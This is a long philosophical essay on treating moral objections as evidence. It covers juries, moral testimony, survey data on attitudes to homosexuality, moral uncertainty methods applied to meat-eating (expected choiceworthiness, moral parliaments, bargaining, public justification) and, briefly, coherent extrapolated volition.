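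Devlin's jury is hard to count as twelve separate judgements because its members talk before they agree. If twelve people reached the same view separately, each with a reliability of 0.55, the odds would be about 11 to 1 in favour of their verdict. If eleven of them gave way to a forceful foreman, the odds would be 11 to 9. Discussion can also improve people's judgement, for instance by correcting a juror's false belief about disease, and this benefit may outweigh the loss of independence. But Devlin wanted unanimity as a sign of what society felt, and unanimity is a poor guide to how many jurors reached their view separately.

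The calculation can include Dworkin's filter, which gives no weight to answers based on prejudice, disgust, false beliefs or hearsay. Suppose it removes 50 of the 70 objectors. That leaves 20 against 30, and the odds are about 7 to 1 that the acts are not wrong. But people on the tolerant side can repeat slogans too. If ten of the 30 do so and are also removed, the count is 20 against 20 and the odds are even. The 7 to 1 odds would then have resulted from checking only the objectors' reasons.

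### Taking someone's word about right and wrong

It is normal to take a stranger's word for the time of a train, but odd to believe that an act is wrong only because a stranger says so. Philosophers disagree about how much this oddity matters.

In *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009), Alison Hills argues that morality calls for understanding, which means grasping why an act is wrong and being able to apply the reasons to new cases. Someone can learn from a reliable friend that an act is wrong and still lack this understanding. English law shows why understanding matters, since it punished sex between men but had no equivalent offence for women. A system given only the rule that sex between men is wrong could not determine whether sex between women is wrong too. If it were also given the reason, it could work out the answer, or discover that the reason was a bad one.

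Sarah McGrath (2009), in *The Puzzle of Pure Moral Deference*, asks why it seems so strange for people to defer when they already know the ordinary facts and lack only the moral verdict. One possible explanation is that there are no moral facts for an expert to know, but McGrath doesn't claim that this is established. Paulina Sliwa (2012), in *In Defense of Moral Testimony*, thinks the strangeness is easy to exaggerate. People ask friends for moral advice all the time, especially when they suspect that anger or self-interest is distorting their own judgement.

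In *A Defense of Moral Deference*, David Enoch (2014) argues that deferring to someone with better moral judgement can reduce the risk of doing wrong. He imagines a man who tends to support his country's wars at first and later decide they were unjustified, while a friend has opposed them from the start. Enoch argues that when the man has to decide what to do about another proposed war, he should follow his friend. If he relied on his own worse judgement, he would accept a higher risk of helping to do something terrible, and the people being bombed could fairly complain that he valued his moral independence above their lives.

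Enoch is persuasive about decisions, because an official who must vote tomorrow on whether to keep a criminal law can't wait until she understands everything about sex. But Hills is right that bare testimony leaves out something a decision-maker needs, which a system can usually get by asking objectors for their reasons. Those reasons also help the system judge how reliable the objectors are.

### Checking a witness without knowing the answer

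In *Skepticism about Moral Expertise as a Puzzle for Moral Realism* (2011), McGrath argues that we can't check moral judges the way we check weather forecasters, because we have no access to the moral facts apart from the judgements we want to test. This is the weakest point of the evidential treatment, because the calculation depends on whether r is above or below one half, and we have no independent way to find out.

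Enoch's war supporter uses a partial substitute, measuring his friend's judgement against the conclusions he himself reaches later, when he is calmer and knows more. A system could similarly test which of people's present judgements predict what they will think after learning the facts and reflecting. It could do this without knowing the moral answer, but the test assumes that reflection usually helps, and sometimes reflection only makes people better at defending what they already thought.

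The system can also test the factual beliefs behind a conviction. In 1957, the year of the Wolfenden report, the psychologist Evelyn Hooker published a study of 30 homosexual and 30 heterosexual men, matched for age, education and IQ. Expert judges could not tell from the men's personality tests which of them were homosexual. Many people then believed that homosexuality was a mental illness, and some condemned it partly for that reason. The system could give less weight to convictions that depended on this belief, without assuming anything about whether the acts were right. But Hooker's results would give it no reason to discount the conviction of a man who condemned the acts as contrary to God's law.

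Another method is to apply people's reasoning to cases on which both sides now agree. If those who condemn homosexuality as unnatural would have to condemn contact lenses for the same reason, their reasoning is unreliable by their own standards. Both sides could still be wrong about the cases they agree on. Testing for consistency has a similar weakness, because even a fanatic can be perfectly consistent, although people who contradict themselves must be wrong somewhere.

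The same difficulty affects disputes between people who seem equally well placed to judge. In an example from the philosopher David Christensen, two friends with good records at arithmetic work out their shares of a restaurant bill. One gets $43 and the other $45, and each should become much less confident in their answer. In *Reflection and Disagreement* (2007), Adam Elga holds that people should give an equally good judge's view the same weight as their own, but he denies that this forces opponents on abortion to become agnostic. Such opponents, like his Ann and Beth, typically also disagree about many related questions, so from Ann's point of view Beth has been wrong repeatedly and isn't an equally good judge.

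Elga's reply is fair to Ann, who has to start from her own beliefs, but it would be dangerous in a system with power over both women. The system could rate everyone who disagreed with it on related questions as less reliable, and each lower rating would make it more confident in its original views. It can limit this by estimating reliability from things both sides accept and leaving out the disputed judgement. When the two sides share little common ground, it should keep r close to one half and learn little from either side.

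### Disgust, self-interest and the accused

A debunking argument is an attempt to discredit a belief by explaining where it came from. If a man condemns homosexuality only because the thought of it disgusts him, a critic may say that he would condemn it whether or not it was wrong.

Suppose a witness says "wrong" with probability 0.8 whether or not the act is wrong. His answer multiplies the odds that the act is wrong by 0.8/0.8, which is 1, so the system should ignore it. A successful debunking argument removes a witness in this way, but it doesn't turn him into a witness for the other side. If a system debunked every objector and every defender, it would be back at its starting odds.

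Devlin thought that moral laws depend on feelings such as the disgust almost everyone feels at deliberate cruelty to animals. His example shows that disgust can accompany a correct judgement. But people also feel disgust at open wounds and unfamiliar food, and for much of American history people felt it at marriages between black and white people, so it arises readily where nothing is morally wrong.

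It is also hard to show that disgust causes a particular moral belief. Yoel Inbar and colleagues (2009) found that people who are easily disgusted tended to show more intuitive disapproval of gay people, but a correlation doesn't establish which came first. Other psychologists have exposed people to a bad smell or a filthy desk before asking for moral judgements. When Justin Landy and Geoffrey Goodwin (2015) pooled these experiments, they found that disgust made judgements only very slightly harsher, and even this effect vanished once they corrected for the tendency to publish positive results. So a system shouldn't assume that condemnation comes from disgust. It has better grounds for discounting the view of someone who, when asked for a reason, mentions only disgust.

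Self-interest also distorts testimony, most obviously when people testify about their own conduct. Three homosexual men gave evidence to the Wolfenden Committee, among them Peter Wildeblood, a journalist who had gone to prison under the law it was reviewing. Such a man had a strong motive to deny that he had done wrong. If he would deny it with probability 0.9 if the acts were innocent and 0.8 if they were wrong, his denial multiplies the odds of innocence by only 9/8. If he instead said that the acts were wrong, the odds that they were would double, because he would say so with probability 0.2 if they were wrong and 0.1 if they were innocent.

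Lawyers give extra weight to confessions for the same reason, but it would be unwise to do so when a homosexual man in the 1950s condemned his own desires. Many such men had learned from churches, schools and doctors to be ashamed of themselves, so he might be repeating what the majority had learned from the same sources. He might also have hoped for leniency.

The majority had interests too, though less obvious ones. Most supporters of the ban gave up nothing under it, since they had no wish to do what it forbade. They therefore had no motive to excuse the acts, but also none to think carefully before condemning them. Similarly, a person's support for a tax is better evidence that he has considered the matter if he will have to pay the tax himself.

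However much weight Wildeblood's moral verdict deserved, he knew what most of his critics could only guess at, such as whether men like him loved their partners and how much of their unhappiness came from the law rather than from their desires. His testimony bore directly on any objection based on the belief that such relationships were always loveless. A system that ignored him as an interested party would lose some of its best evidence about the facts. It would also commit what the philosopher Miranda Fricker calls testimonial injustice if it gave his testimony less weight because of a prejudice against people like him.

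### Forty years of survey answers

The British Social Attitudes survey has asked since 1983 whether sexual relations between two adults of the same sex are wrong. People choose from five answers, and the table shows the two extremes.

| Year | Always wrong | Not wrong at all |
|---|---|---|
| 1983 | 50% | 17% |
| 1987 | 64% | 11% |
| 2012 | 22% | 47% |
| 2022 | 9% | 67% |

Disapproval rose sharply during the early years of the AIDS epidemic, and then collapsed. Parliament had legalised private acts between men over 21 in England and Wales in 1967, but in 1987 most people still thought such acts were always wrong, whatever they believed about legal enforcement.

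Under the welfare treatment, the figures show a change in what would satisfy people. The case for a ban was stronger in 1987 than in 2022 simply because more people wanted to condemn the acts, and both calculations could be correct. Under the evidential treatment, the two polls record opinions on the same question. If adults in the same relationship and circumstances did nothing wrong in 2022, they did nothing wrong in 1987 either.

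A system that took each poll at face value would draw opposite conclusions about same-sex relations from the 1987 and 2022 polls. If it counted the extreme answers out of every 100 people as independent testimony with a reliability of 0.55, the 1987 poll would give odds of more than 40,000 to 1 that same-sex relations are wrong, and the 2022 poll alone would give odds of more than 110,000 to 1 that they are not. Pooling the two polls would leave odds of less than 3 to 1 in favour of the later view. Since the majority can't have been right both times, the main lesson is that people's answers are much less independent, or much less reliable, than the calculation assumes.

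The change in opinion doesn't by itself show which majority was mistaken. Opinion also moved towards condemnation between 1983 and 1987, and few people would call that a moral discovery. People may change their minds because they have learned something, or because their friends, newspapers and laws have changed. Opinion can also shift without anyone reconsidering, if older people die and younger ones grow up with different teachers. If a country became steadily more hostile to homosexuality over forty years, its graph would look similar but slope in the opposite direction.

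Before giving the later answers more weight, a system has to examine why answers changed. Many people in 2022 plausibly knew more. Far more of them had openly gay friends or relatives, so they had less need to rely on rumour about how gay people lived, and fewer believed that homosexuality was an illness. People of different generations also became more accepting, which suggests that many changed their own minds. But much of the change was probably conformity. Someone who says "not wrong at all" because everyone he knows would say the same fails Dworkin's fourth test, as did earlier respondents who disapproved for the same reason.

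### From nosy to unreliable

A homosexual man in 1957 could tell his critics to mind their own business, but that would not have shown they were mistaken, just as it would not have shown that the prude was wrong about the novel. To challenge their judgment, he would have had to say they were in no position to know. This was often true. The traits that lead people to meddle often make them unreliable judges too, and many of his critics knew no homosexual men, believed false things about them and were repeating what they had heard.

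But the two complaints are different, and sometimes they conflict. A court removes a juror for having a stake in the case, whereas people dismiss a neighbour's complaint as nosy because he has no stake in the matter. Sen, whose example of the prude and the lewd made nosiness a problem for economists, later argued in *The Idea of Justice* (2009) that distant people should be heard on questions of justice because they can expose local prejudice. He took the idea from Adam Smith, who noted that in ancient Athens even the philosophers accepted the killing of unwanted infants, because custom had made it seem normal. A foreigner who objected would not have been nosy, since killing an infant is not a private matter, but distance has the same advantage when the conduct is private.

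In the town with the household of three, the man next door might object because he is in love with one of them, worries about the value of his house, or wants to stay friends with the neighbours who started the petition. A retired judge who lives 300 miles away and has never met any of these people has none of those motives. His wish that the three live apart is nosier than the neighbour's, but his opinion on the general question of whether three people may marry could be better evidence. He could also be wrong about things the neighbour sees every day, such as whether one of the three is afraid of the other two. The household might reasonably want to hear his argument but refuse him any say in whether they stay together.

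## Objections to eating meat: weighing moral theories by credence

A vegan who asks her colleagues to stop eating bacon gains nothing for herself if they agree, so her wish is an external preference. If only human preferences count, it looks nosy, because lunch seems as personal a matter as whether you sleep on your back. She would answer that lunch also concerns the pig that was killed for it. People don't call a woman nosy for reporting a neighbour who beats his child, and the vegan thinks she is doing the same sort of thing for an animal whose preferences aren't counted.

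Whether her objection to eating meat is nosy therefore depends on whether she is right. If pigs matter morally, the meal has a victim and she isn't being nosy. A system that discards her objection as nosy relies on the assumption that pigs don't matter. The neighbours' objection to the household of three was different, because they could be right about marriage even if the household harmed nobody.

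The welfare treatment gives a vegan's objection some weight, but oddly, it does so because she is distressed. Suppose five vegans work in an office with 95 people who eat meat, and the system counts only human preferences. The vegans' distress is then the pigs' only protection. That protection grows if the vegans become more upset and disappears if they become resigned, though the pigs suffer just as much either way. A utilitarian can avoid this by counting the pigs' own suffering, but that relies on the claim that animal suffering matters, which the vegan and her colleagues may disagree about.

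### From survey answers to credences

PhilPapers' 2020 *Survey Results* gives 1,764 philosophers' answers to the question of whether it is permissible to eat animals and animal products in ordinary circumstances. About 48 per cent accepted or leaned towards omnivorism (both are permissible), 26 per cent vegetarianism (only animal products are) and 18 per cent veganism (neither is). A few chose more than one answer, but clearly more than four in ten thought it impermissible to eat animals.

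People outside philosophy seem much less likely to object to eating meat. Faunalytics' *Do Ethicists Eat Less Meat?* describes a 2009 survey of professors. Almost 60 per cent of ethicists thought it wrong to eat the meat of mammals, compared with just under 45 per cent of other philosophers and 19.6 per cent of professors in other subjects. Professors in other subjects are a poor sample of the public, though probably a better one than philosophers.

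The last figure shows how many people hold a view, not how confident they are, so it cannot be read as a credence of about 0.2 that eating meat is wrong. If 100 people each have a credence of 0.4 that it is wrong, and a pollster makes them choose, all 100 will say that it is permissible and the share who call it wrong will be zero. The phrase "accept or lean towards" also hides differences in confidence, because it groups a philosopher who is barely persuaded with one who is certain.

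As with the polls on homosexuality, how to turn the share of respondents who hold a view into a credence depends on how reliable and independent the respondents are. Most respondents here also have an interest in the answer. In a survey reported in *Young Female Philosophers Must Feel Bad* (2010), 78 per cent of those who never ate mammal meat said that eating it was bad, against 32 per cent of those who sometimes did. Perhaps the belief made people give up meat, or perhaps eating it made the belief uncomfortable. The questions also differ, since "bad", "wrong" and "impermissible in ordinary circumstances" don't mean the same thing, and someone could condemn factory farms while approving of hunting.

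*Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) distinguishes the credences people have from those they ought to have, and leaves open which should guide decisions. *Moral Uncertainty and Public Justification* (Barrett and Schmidt, 2024) considers treating the spread of beliefs in a population as the society's credences, but points out that someone must decide whose beliefs to include and how to combine them. The credence of 0.2 in the following calculations is an assumption and does not come from a survey.

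### A meal and a ban

MacAskill and colleagues use "choiceworthiness" for the strength of the reasons to choose an option. With credences p₁, p₂ and so on, and values v₁, v₂ and so on, the rule that scored the prude's and the lewd's options is:

expected choiceworthiness = p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + …

Suppose a diner has a credence of 0.2 that eating factory-farmed meat is wrong and 0.8 that it is harmless. Eating it is worth −100 if it is wrong and +5, for the pleasure of the meal, if it is harmless. The expected value of eating is (0.2 × −100) + (0.8 × 5) = −16, and the value of abstaining is 0, so she should abstain even though she thinks eating is probably fine. Eating has an expected value above 0 only if her credence that it is wrong is below 1/21, or about 0.05.

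Makins (2025), in *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty*, compares this to wearing a seatbelt. A driver expects to arrive safely but wears the belt anyway, because a crash would be so much worse than the discomfort. Under a rival rule, My Favourite Theory, people should follow whichever theory they find most likely, so the diner should eat. Barry and Tomlin (2016), in *Moral Uncertainty and Permissibility*, reject that rule because of its results when the stakes are high. Their example is a woman who is 51 per cent confident that abortion is permissible but thinks it is akin to murder if it is impermissible. They say people wouldn't ordinarily accept even a 20 per cent chance of doing something that bad.

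My Favourite Theory's recommendations also depend on how finely people divide theories. Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, imagine someone who is 90 per cent confident in utilitarianism and 10 per cent confident in egoism, the theory that people should pursue their own interests. If she divides her confidence in utilitarianism equally among ten versions of it, each gets 9 per cent, and egoism becomes her favourite theory.

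A ban on factory-farmed meat needs a separate calculation. The next table uses illustrative values on the same scale, where abstaining and having no ban both score 0.

| Option | If eating is wrong | If eating is harmless | Score at credence 0.2 | Credence at which the score is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eating the meat | −100 | +5 | −16 | 0.05 |
| Banning the meat | +80 | −30 | −8 | 0.27 |

The ban is worth less than 100 if eating the meat is wrong, because some people would buy it illegally and policing them would also do harm. It does far more than 5 in harm if eating the meat is harmless, because the state would be forcing people to change how they live for no good reason. If the credence that eating the meat is wrong is between about 0.05 and 0.27, the system should advise people to give it up but should not make them. The enforcement premise explains why a ban requires a higher credence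 than advice does.

These numbers still depend on the assumption that a ban would be justified if eating meat were wrong, and Dworkin rejected that inference for pornography. Suppose the system assigns a probability of only 0.5 to the claim that the wrongness of eating meat would justify a ban, and an unjustified ban counts as a loss of 30 whether or not eating meat is wrong. The ban then passes only if the credence that eating meat is wrong is above 0.55.

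The enforcement premise is easier to defend here than for the novel or the household. Mill allowed society to use force to prevent harm to others, and if eating meat is wrong, the most likely reason is that it harms others. Most of the dispute is then about whether pigs count as "others" under Mill's principle.

### When a tiny credence decides

A ban might be worth far more than 80. Barrett and Schmidt put the number of animals killed in factory farms at more than 100 billion a year, and argue that someone with a credence of only 0.05 that this is wrong should still find it disastrous in expectation. If the ban is worth 10,000 when eating meat is wrong, a system that was 99.7 per cent sure that eating meat is harmless would still forbid it, because the expected gain of 10,000 × 0.003 = 30 exceeds the expected loss of 30 × 0.997 = 29.91.

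Philosophers call this swamping, or fanaticism. In *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019) describe a woman called Heiyau who is almost sure that insects feel nothing. But about 10¹⁹ insects are alive at any time, more than a billion per person, so she spends nearly all her time and money trying to relieve any suffering they might feel.

This result may please people who object to eating meat, but the same arithmetic could also support people who object to the household of three. Suppose one neighbour believes that God will damn the whole town for tolerating the household. If damnation is bad enough, even a one-in-a-million credence in his belief is a reason to break up the household. The welfare treatment would count his wish as one among a thousand, weighted by how much he cared, but the evidential treatment lets him outweigh everyone else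 by describing a sufficiently terrible wrong. Makins notes that the sum has no defined value if he says that damnation is infinitely bad and another theory makes persecution infinitely bad.

Some philosophers are prepared to accept fanaticism, and Greaves and Cotton-Barratt are not sure that it is a fault. Makins observes that swamping and sensitivity to stakes are the same feature of the rule. If a 20 per cent chance of a serious wrong can outweigh a pleasant meal, it is hard to say when a smaller chance of a greater wrong should stop counting. Newberry and Ord cite work by Nick Beckstead showing that any method of handling uncertainty must be reckless in this way, too timid about large gains, or inconsistent in how it ranks options from one choice to the next.

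A system can also look for extreme theories on the other side. If it has a credence of 0.003 in a theory on which forcing people to change their diet is an outrage worth −10,000, the two possibilities cancel, and the ban fails because of its ordinary cost. But the ban would pass if the credence that eating meat is wrong were 0.007, and nobody can estimate such small credences that finely. This is an equally good reason to distrust the argument for the ban and any argument against it that relies on such numbers.

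Makins proposes that the numbers should measure how much a person would desire an option if a theory were true, not how much value the theory assigns to it. A man who loves bacon might say that he would want to give it up if eating it were wrong, but not 2,000 times as much as he now wants to eat it. His answer reflects both his moral commitments and his own interests, so a theory that assigns enormous values can't determine it alone. This seems sensible for someone deciding what to eat. But if a lawmaker used this method, the fate of pigs would depend on how much the lawmaker would care about them, and treating moral objections as evidence was supposed to avoid deciding right and wrong by what people happen to want.

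### Comparing value across theories

The sums so far treat −100 on one theory and +5 on another as amounts of the same thing. Makins gives two reasons to doubt that they are.

The theories may be about different things. A utilitarian condemns pork because of the pain it causes, while a religious rule may forbid it however the pig lived and died. Neither theory specifies how much pain would be as bad as breaking the rule. Some moral codes, such as the Ten Commandments, don't quantify wrongs at all, so they give no measure of how much worse it is to steal than to covet.

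Even theories about the same thing may lack a common scale. A theory's numbers show how large one difference in value is compared with another, and multiplying them all by the same positive number leaves those comparisons unchanged. Makins imagines a lottery winner who wants to give her money away. She has a credence of 0.4 in an impartial theory that values a gift to a malaria charity at 1,000 and a gift to her family at 10. She has a credence of 0.6 in a theory of family duty that values them at 40 and 60. Weighted by her credences, the gift to the charity has a total value of 424 and the gift to her family 40. But if she divides both of the impartial theory's numbers by 100, they become 10 and 0.1, which represent the same theory, and the totals become 28 for the charity and about 36 for her family.

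The diner has the same problem. If she changes −100 to −4, eating scores +3.2, so she may eat the bacon. The original figure seemed natural only because it matched an intuition that cruelty matters much more than a meal.

Some comparisons are easier than this suggests. Suppose two versions of utilitarianism differ only over whether pigs count. It is natural to give an hour of human pleasure the same value in both, and then measure the pig's suffering against it. Neither theory requires this, as Makins would point out, but we would need a special reason to say that the same pleasure becomes more or less valuable because pigs matter too. Comparing either version with a religious rule against pork is much harder.

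Another remedy is to give every theory equal influence by making the distance between its best and worst options the same. With only two options, a ban and no ban, each theory assigns 1 to one and 0 to the other. The ban then scores p, the total credence in theories that favour it, and no ban scores 1 − p, so the ban passes only if p is above one half. This prevents a theory from determining the result just because it assigns enormous stakes, but it also removes the diner's reason to abstain when she is 80 per cent sure that eating meat is harmless. A more refined version equalises how widely each theory's values vary across many decisions. A theory can then give meat much more weight than most other matters, but it has less influence on those matters.

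MacAskill and colleagues recommend maximising expected choiceworthiness where the moral theories allow it, and using other methods where the theories supply less information.

### A parliament with a lottery

Bostrom (2009), in *Moral uncertainty*, suggested a method that doesn't need a common scale. Each moral theory has delegates in an imaginary parliament, in proportion to its credence. The delegates bargain and vote, and a person who is unsure what to do follows their decision. In some other proposals, the delegates represent people instead of theories.

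Newberry and Ord illustrate the idea with Kira, who is choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry, and would enjoy them in that order. She has a credence of 0.4 that only human welfare matters, 0.3 that the welfare of animals such as pigs also matters but that of clams is negligible, 0.1 that all animals' welfare matters, including clams', and 0.2 in a rule against ever eating pork. Under the theory she finds most likely, she should choose the pie. The linguine is the option most likely to be permissible, since two theories with a combined credence of 0.5 allow it. But 60 of her 100 delegates strongly object to the pie and 10 to the linguine, while none strongly objects to the curry, so Newberry and Ord expect the parliament to choose the curry.

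The result depends on the voting rule. Under majority rule, the 80 delegates who think eating meat is harmless could ignore the 20 who think it is wrong. Newberry and Ord tentatively favour proportional chances voting, in which an option with 20 per cent of the votes has a 20 per cent chance of winning. This gives a large party a reason to bargain with a small one.

This parliament can consider the proposed ban alongside one other option, welfare standards that would require farmers to give pigs more space and kill them less painfully. Suppose the standards have a value of 50 if eating meat is wrong, and −3 if it is harmless, because bacon would be more expensive.

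| Result | Value to the 20 delegates who think eating wrong | Value to the 80 delegates who think it harmless |
|---|---|---|
| No law | 0 | 0 |
| Ban | 80 | −30 |
| Welfare standards | 50 | −3 |
| No deal: 20% chance of a ban, 80% of no law | 16 | −6 |

Both groups do better with the standards than with the lottery, so they have good reason to agree on them. If the majority lost more than 6 under the standards, it would prefer the lottery. With only five delegates on the animals' side, the majority would expect to lose just 1.5 from the lottery, so it would refuse these standards but might accept weaker ones.

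The standards also have the highest expected choiceworthiness, at 10 − 2.4 = 7.6, compared with −8 for the ban and 0 for no law. The first calculation favoured no help for the pigs only because no law other than a ban was on offer. The parliament's advantage is that its delegates have a reason to look for other options.

The two methods differ sharply when the stakes are high. Suppose again that the credence that eating meat is wrong is 0.003 and that a ban would be worth 10,000 if it is. Expected choiceworthiness favours the ban over no law. In a parliament of 1,000, three delegates represent the animals, and the majority has a 0.3 per cent chance of losing 30, an expected loss of 0.09. The majority might agree to a label on the packaging to avoid that risk. The three delegates gain no extra votes by insisting that the matter is very important. They could, however, vote with the majority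 on roads and schools in return for a stronger law on pigs, and Bostrom thought a theory with low credence should sometimes prevail through such trades.

Holding the lottery would sometimes select an option that almost everyone rejects. Bostrom, and later Newberry and Ord, therefore suppose that the delegates bargain believing a lottery will decide, but that the option with the most votes then wins. Real politicians would soon notice this, but the delegates are imaginary, so they can be assumed to keep believing in the lottery.

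A parliament's preferences can also be circular. Suppose a third of the delegates rank a ban first, standards second and no law third. Another third rank standards first, no law second and a ban third. The rest rank no law first, a ban second and standards third, because they think standards merely ease consciences. Different two-thirds majorities would then choose a ban over standards, standards over no law, and no law over a ban. As with the prude and the lewd, the ranking has no top option, and the result may depend on which pair the parliament considers first. Newberry and Ord call this kind of inconsistency a major theoretical defect. Taking every decision of a lifetime together would reduce the problem, but nobody could work out what the delegates would decide.

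### Bargaining without votes

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt make the bargaining exact and leave out the voting. They use a solution that the mathematician John Nash proposed for bargains between people. The model starts from a disagreement point, which is the outcome if the theories reach no agreement. For each option, it calculates the gain over that point by each theory's measure, raises each gain to the power of the credence in that theory, and multiplies the results. It selects the option with the highest product. Changing one theory's units changes every product in the same proportion, so the model still selects the same option and doesn't need to compare value across theories.

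The bargaining model can give strange advice when there are only two options. Greaves's *The Parliamentary Model of Moral Uncertainty* describes someone who is 90 per cent sure that eating meat is permissible and slightly preferable, but has a 10 per cent credence that it is seriously wrong. Maximising expected choiceworthiness would probably lead her to refrain. Under the bargaining model, she should hold a lottery with a 90 per cent chance of eating the meat. A government choosing between a ban and no law, with a credence of 0.2 in the view favouring a ban, would likewise hold a lottery with a 20 per cent chance of a ban, however much the pigs were suffering.

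Suppose that disagreement would leave each theory with its own worst result, which is no law for the theory that eating meat is wrong and a ban for the other. The welfare standards then give the two theories gains of 50 and 27, for a score of 50^0.2 × 27^0.8, or about 30. This is higher than the score of the best lottery between a ban and no law, which is about 22.

But if disagreement instead leads to the lottery with a 20 per cent chance of a ban, disagreement is less bad for the majority. The best result is then roughly a two-thirds chance of the standards and a one-third chance of no law. A weaker law would do equally well if it were worth as much as this lottery on each theory. The best result changes even though the facts about pigs and people are the same. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt admit that no obvious fact settles where the disagreement point should be, because moral theories don't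 actually bargain and nothing would happen if they failed to agree.

The model's recommendations also depend on how decisions are grouped. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt imagine Jenny, whose credence is split equally between utilitarianism and common-sense morality. She must either kill one person or let two die, and give a million dollars either to homeless people or to reducing the risk of human extinction. Utilitarianism slightly favours the killing and strongly favours reducing the risk of extinction. Common-sense morality strongly favours not killing and slightly favours giving to the homeless. If Jenny takes the choices separately, the model recommends tossing a coin for each. If she takes them together, it recommends following each theory on the choice where its preference is stronger, so she kills nobody and gives to reduce the risk of extinction. *Wheeling and dealing* (Plant, 2022)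 examines a related approach in which each theory gets a share of a person's resources to bargain with. That approach suits a charity budget better than a ban, because a ban is hard to divide.

The bargaining model resists fanaticism better than expected choiceworthiness does, though some disagreement points still let an unlikely theory win. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively judged it inferior to at least one version of expected choiceworthiness in their 2019 paper, but in the published version (2024) they call it an open question which is better. For a law on meat, the coin tosses seem a serious objection, since a citizen who lost her livelihood because of one could fairly ask for a reason.

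### Weatherson's objection to hedging

Under all these methods, people should hedge, for instance by avoiding an act because it might be wrong. The philosopher Brian Weatherson thinks this is a mistake. According to both Makins and Greaves, he holds that people ought to do what the true moral theory requires, whatever their credence in it. On this view, if eating pork is harmless, a diner who eats it while unsure has done nothing wrong.

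In *Running Risks Morally* (2014), Weatherson denies that moral recklessness is a separate wrong, and part of his argument concerns motives. A driver who slows down near a school cares about the children, whereas a diner who leaves her bacon because eating it might be wrong seems to care about avoiding wrongdoing herself. Weatherson calls this concern with doing right as such "moral fetishism", a term from the philosopher Michael Smith. On this view, whether a good person cares about pigs depends on whether pigs matter.

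The diner can reply that she leaves the bacon for the pig's sake. She isn't sure how much its pain matters, and she doesn't want to hurt it if its pain matters a great deal. Greaves also objects that Weatherson's advice doesn't guide action, since someone who is unsure which theory is true can't simply follow the true one. Barry and Tomlin add that someone who strongly suspects an act is wrong, and does it anyway despite having plenty of alternatives, seems to make a moral error beyond whatever is wrong with the act.

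Weatherson's point about motives has less force against a government, because farm standards protect pigs whether legislators pass them out of pity or out of anxiety about their own virtue. He also raises a regress problem that is harder for a government to avoid. A government unsure whether to use expected choiceworthiness or a moral parliament would need another rule for that uncertainty, and perhaps another after that. Barrett and Schmidt mention this regress and think there are plausible answers to it. The problem matters in practice because, at a credence of 0.003, one method may lead to a ban on the meat and the other only to a label.

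Even if Weatherson is right, the vegan's testimony can still help a system find out whether eating meat is wrong. Weatherson objects to acting on a credence once there is no more evidence to consider.

### Laws that every reasonable person can accept

Many political philosophers would instead base the meat-eater's complaint on the idea that a law may be unacceptable because the people it coerces could reasonably reject it, even if the moral view behind it is correct. Under the public justification principle, a government may enforce only laws it can justify to every reasonable person. Barrett and Schmidt ask whether morally uncertain governments should adopt this principle as a rule.

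They think it would help for several reasons. If a reasonable person rejects a law, there is a fair chance that she is right. Philosophers who think it is disrespectful to impose laws on people who reasonably reject them might also be right. Some theories treat public justification as valuable in itself, and no plausible theory treats it as bad in itself. Similarly, many moral theories include a presumption against coercion, but none implies that failing to coerce people is wrong in itself. A morally uncertain government should therefore lean at least slightly against coercive laws, which gives some support to a demanding enforcement premise.

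Barrett and Schmidt also use an undemanding test, on which a law is justified to anyone who thinks it better than no law, even if she would have preferred another. They imagine two people who agree that having no law would be disastrous. Each has a favourite law that the other thinks disastrous, but both find a third law tolerable. If a law had to be everyone's first choice, they would have no law. The third law passes the less demanding test, much as the welfare standards passed in the parliament.

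Some reasonable people may reject even a law that prevents a catastrophe. Barrett and Schmidt give the example of a meat tax that would greatly reduce animal suffering. Some people reject it because they think animals have no moral status and resent the moralising. A government that always gave way to them would run a grave moral risk. It could declare them unreasonable, but Barrett and Schmidt advise against this because these people have a significant chance of being right and serious philosophers share their view.

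A presumption against coercion protects people from ordinary moral objections, but gives them almost no protection from a theory that makes the stakes enormous. Suppose the presumption makes the ban 20 units worse whether or not eating meat is wrong. The ban is then worth 60 if eating meat is wrong and −50 if it is harmless, and the credence in wrongness needed to justify the ban rises from 0.27 to 0.45. But if the ban was originally worth 10,000 in the case where eating meat is wrong, the presumption raises the required credence only from 0.003 to 0.005.

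Barrett and Schmidt conclude that public justification should weigh heavily, though high stakes can override it. It should weigh more when a larger number of reasonable people reject a law and when they object more strongly. On this view, meat-eaters' resentment of a ban counts against the ban, partly as evidence that it is a mistake and partly because coercing people who reject a law may be wrong in itself. Outsiders' objections count too, since outsiders may also be right, but they count less than those of the people who would have to obey the ban.

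This compromise requires the government to judge when the stakes are high enough to override people's objections, and people who disagree about the moral status of pigs will disagree about that too. A strict principle would avoid that judgement, but it would give a veto to every reasonable person who wants to keep eating pork and none to the pigs, because nobody can justify a law to them.

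## Coherent extrapolated volition: seats for people or seats for theories

Barrett and Schmidt's government has to justify its laws to people as they are now. But someone who rejects a meat tax today might accept it after learning more about pigs, and a neighbour who wants the household of three broken up might lose interest after getting to know them. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that a superintelligence should act on what people would want after changes like these.

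In Yudkowsky's simplest example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Fred's decision is to take box A, but his "volition" is for box B. Under coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), the system would model each person's mind and estimate what we would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had developed further together. It would then act where the results agreed strongly enough.

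Extrapolation can remove objections to other people as well as factual mistakes. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve and says it is because Steve hurts people. The system finds that Fred really hates Steve, believes hatred is never a reason to kill, and hopes to become someone who hates nobody. With less hatred, Fred would be horrified by his plan, so Yudkowsky would not count it as part of Fred's volition. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account of the proposal, gives a milder example of a man who campaigns to outlaw green shoes and thinks he does so out of kindness. If he could read a printout of his emotions, he would find a lot of bitterness towards people who wear green shoes, and would change his mind.

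The system also works out which of his desires Fred would want it to count. Sen's liberal prude asks society to ignore his wish about what the lewd reads. Under CEV, the system would ignore that wish if the prude would ask it to on reflection, even if he hasn't asked. Goodin's planner needed her own reasons for filtering out a preference, but under CEV the reasons come from the person who holds the preference.

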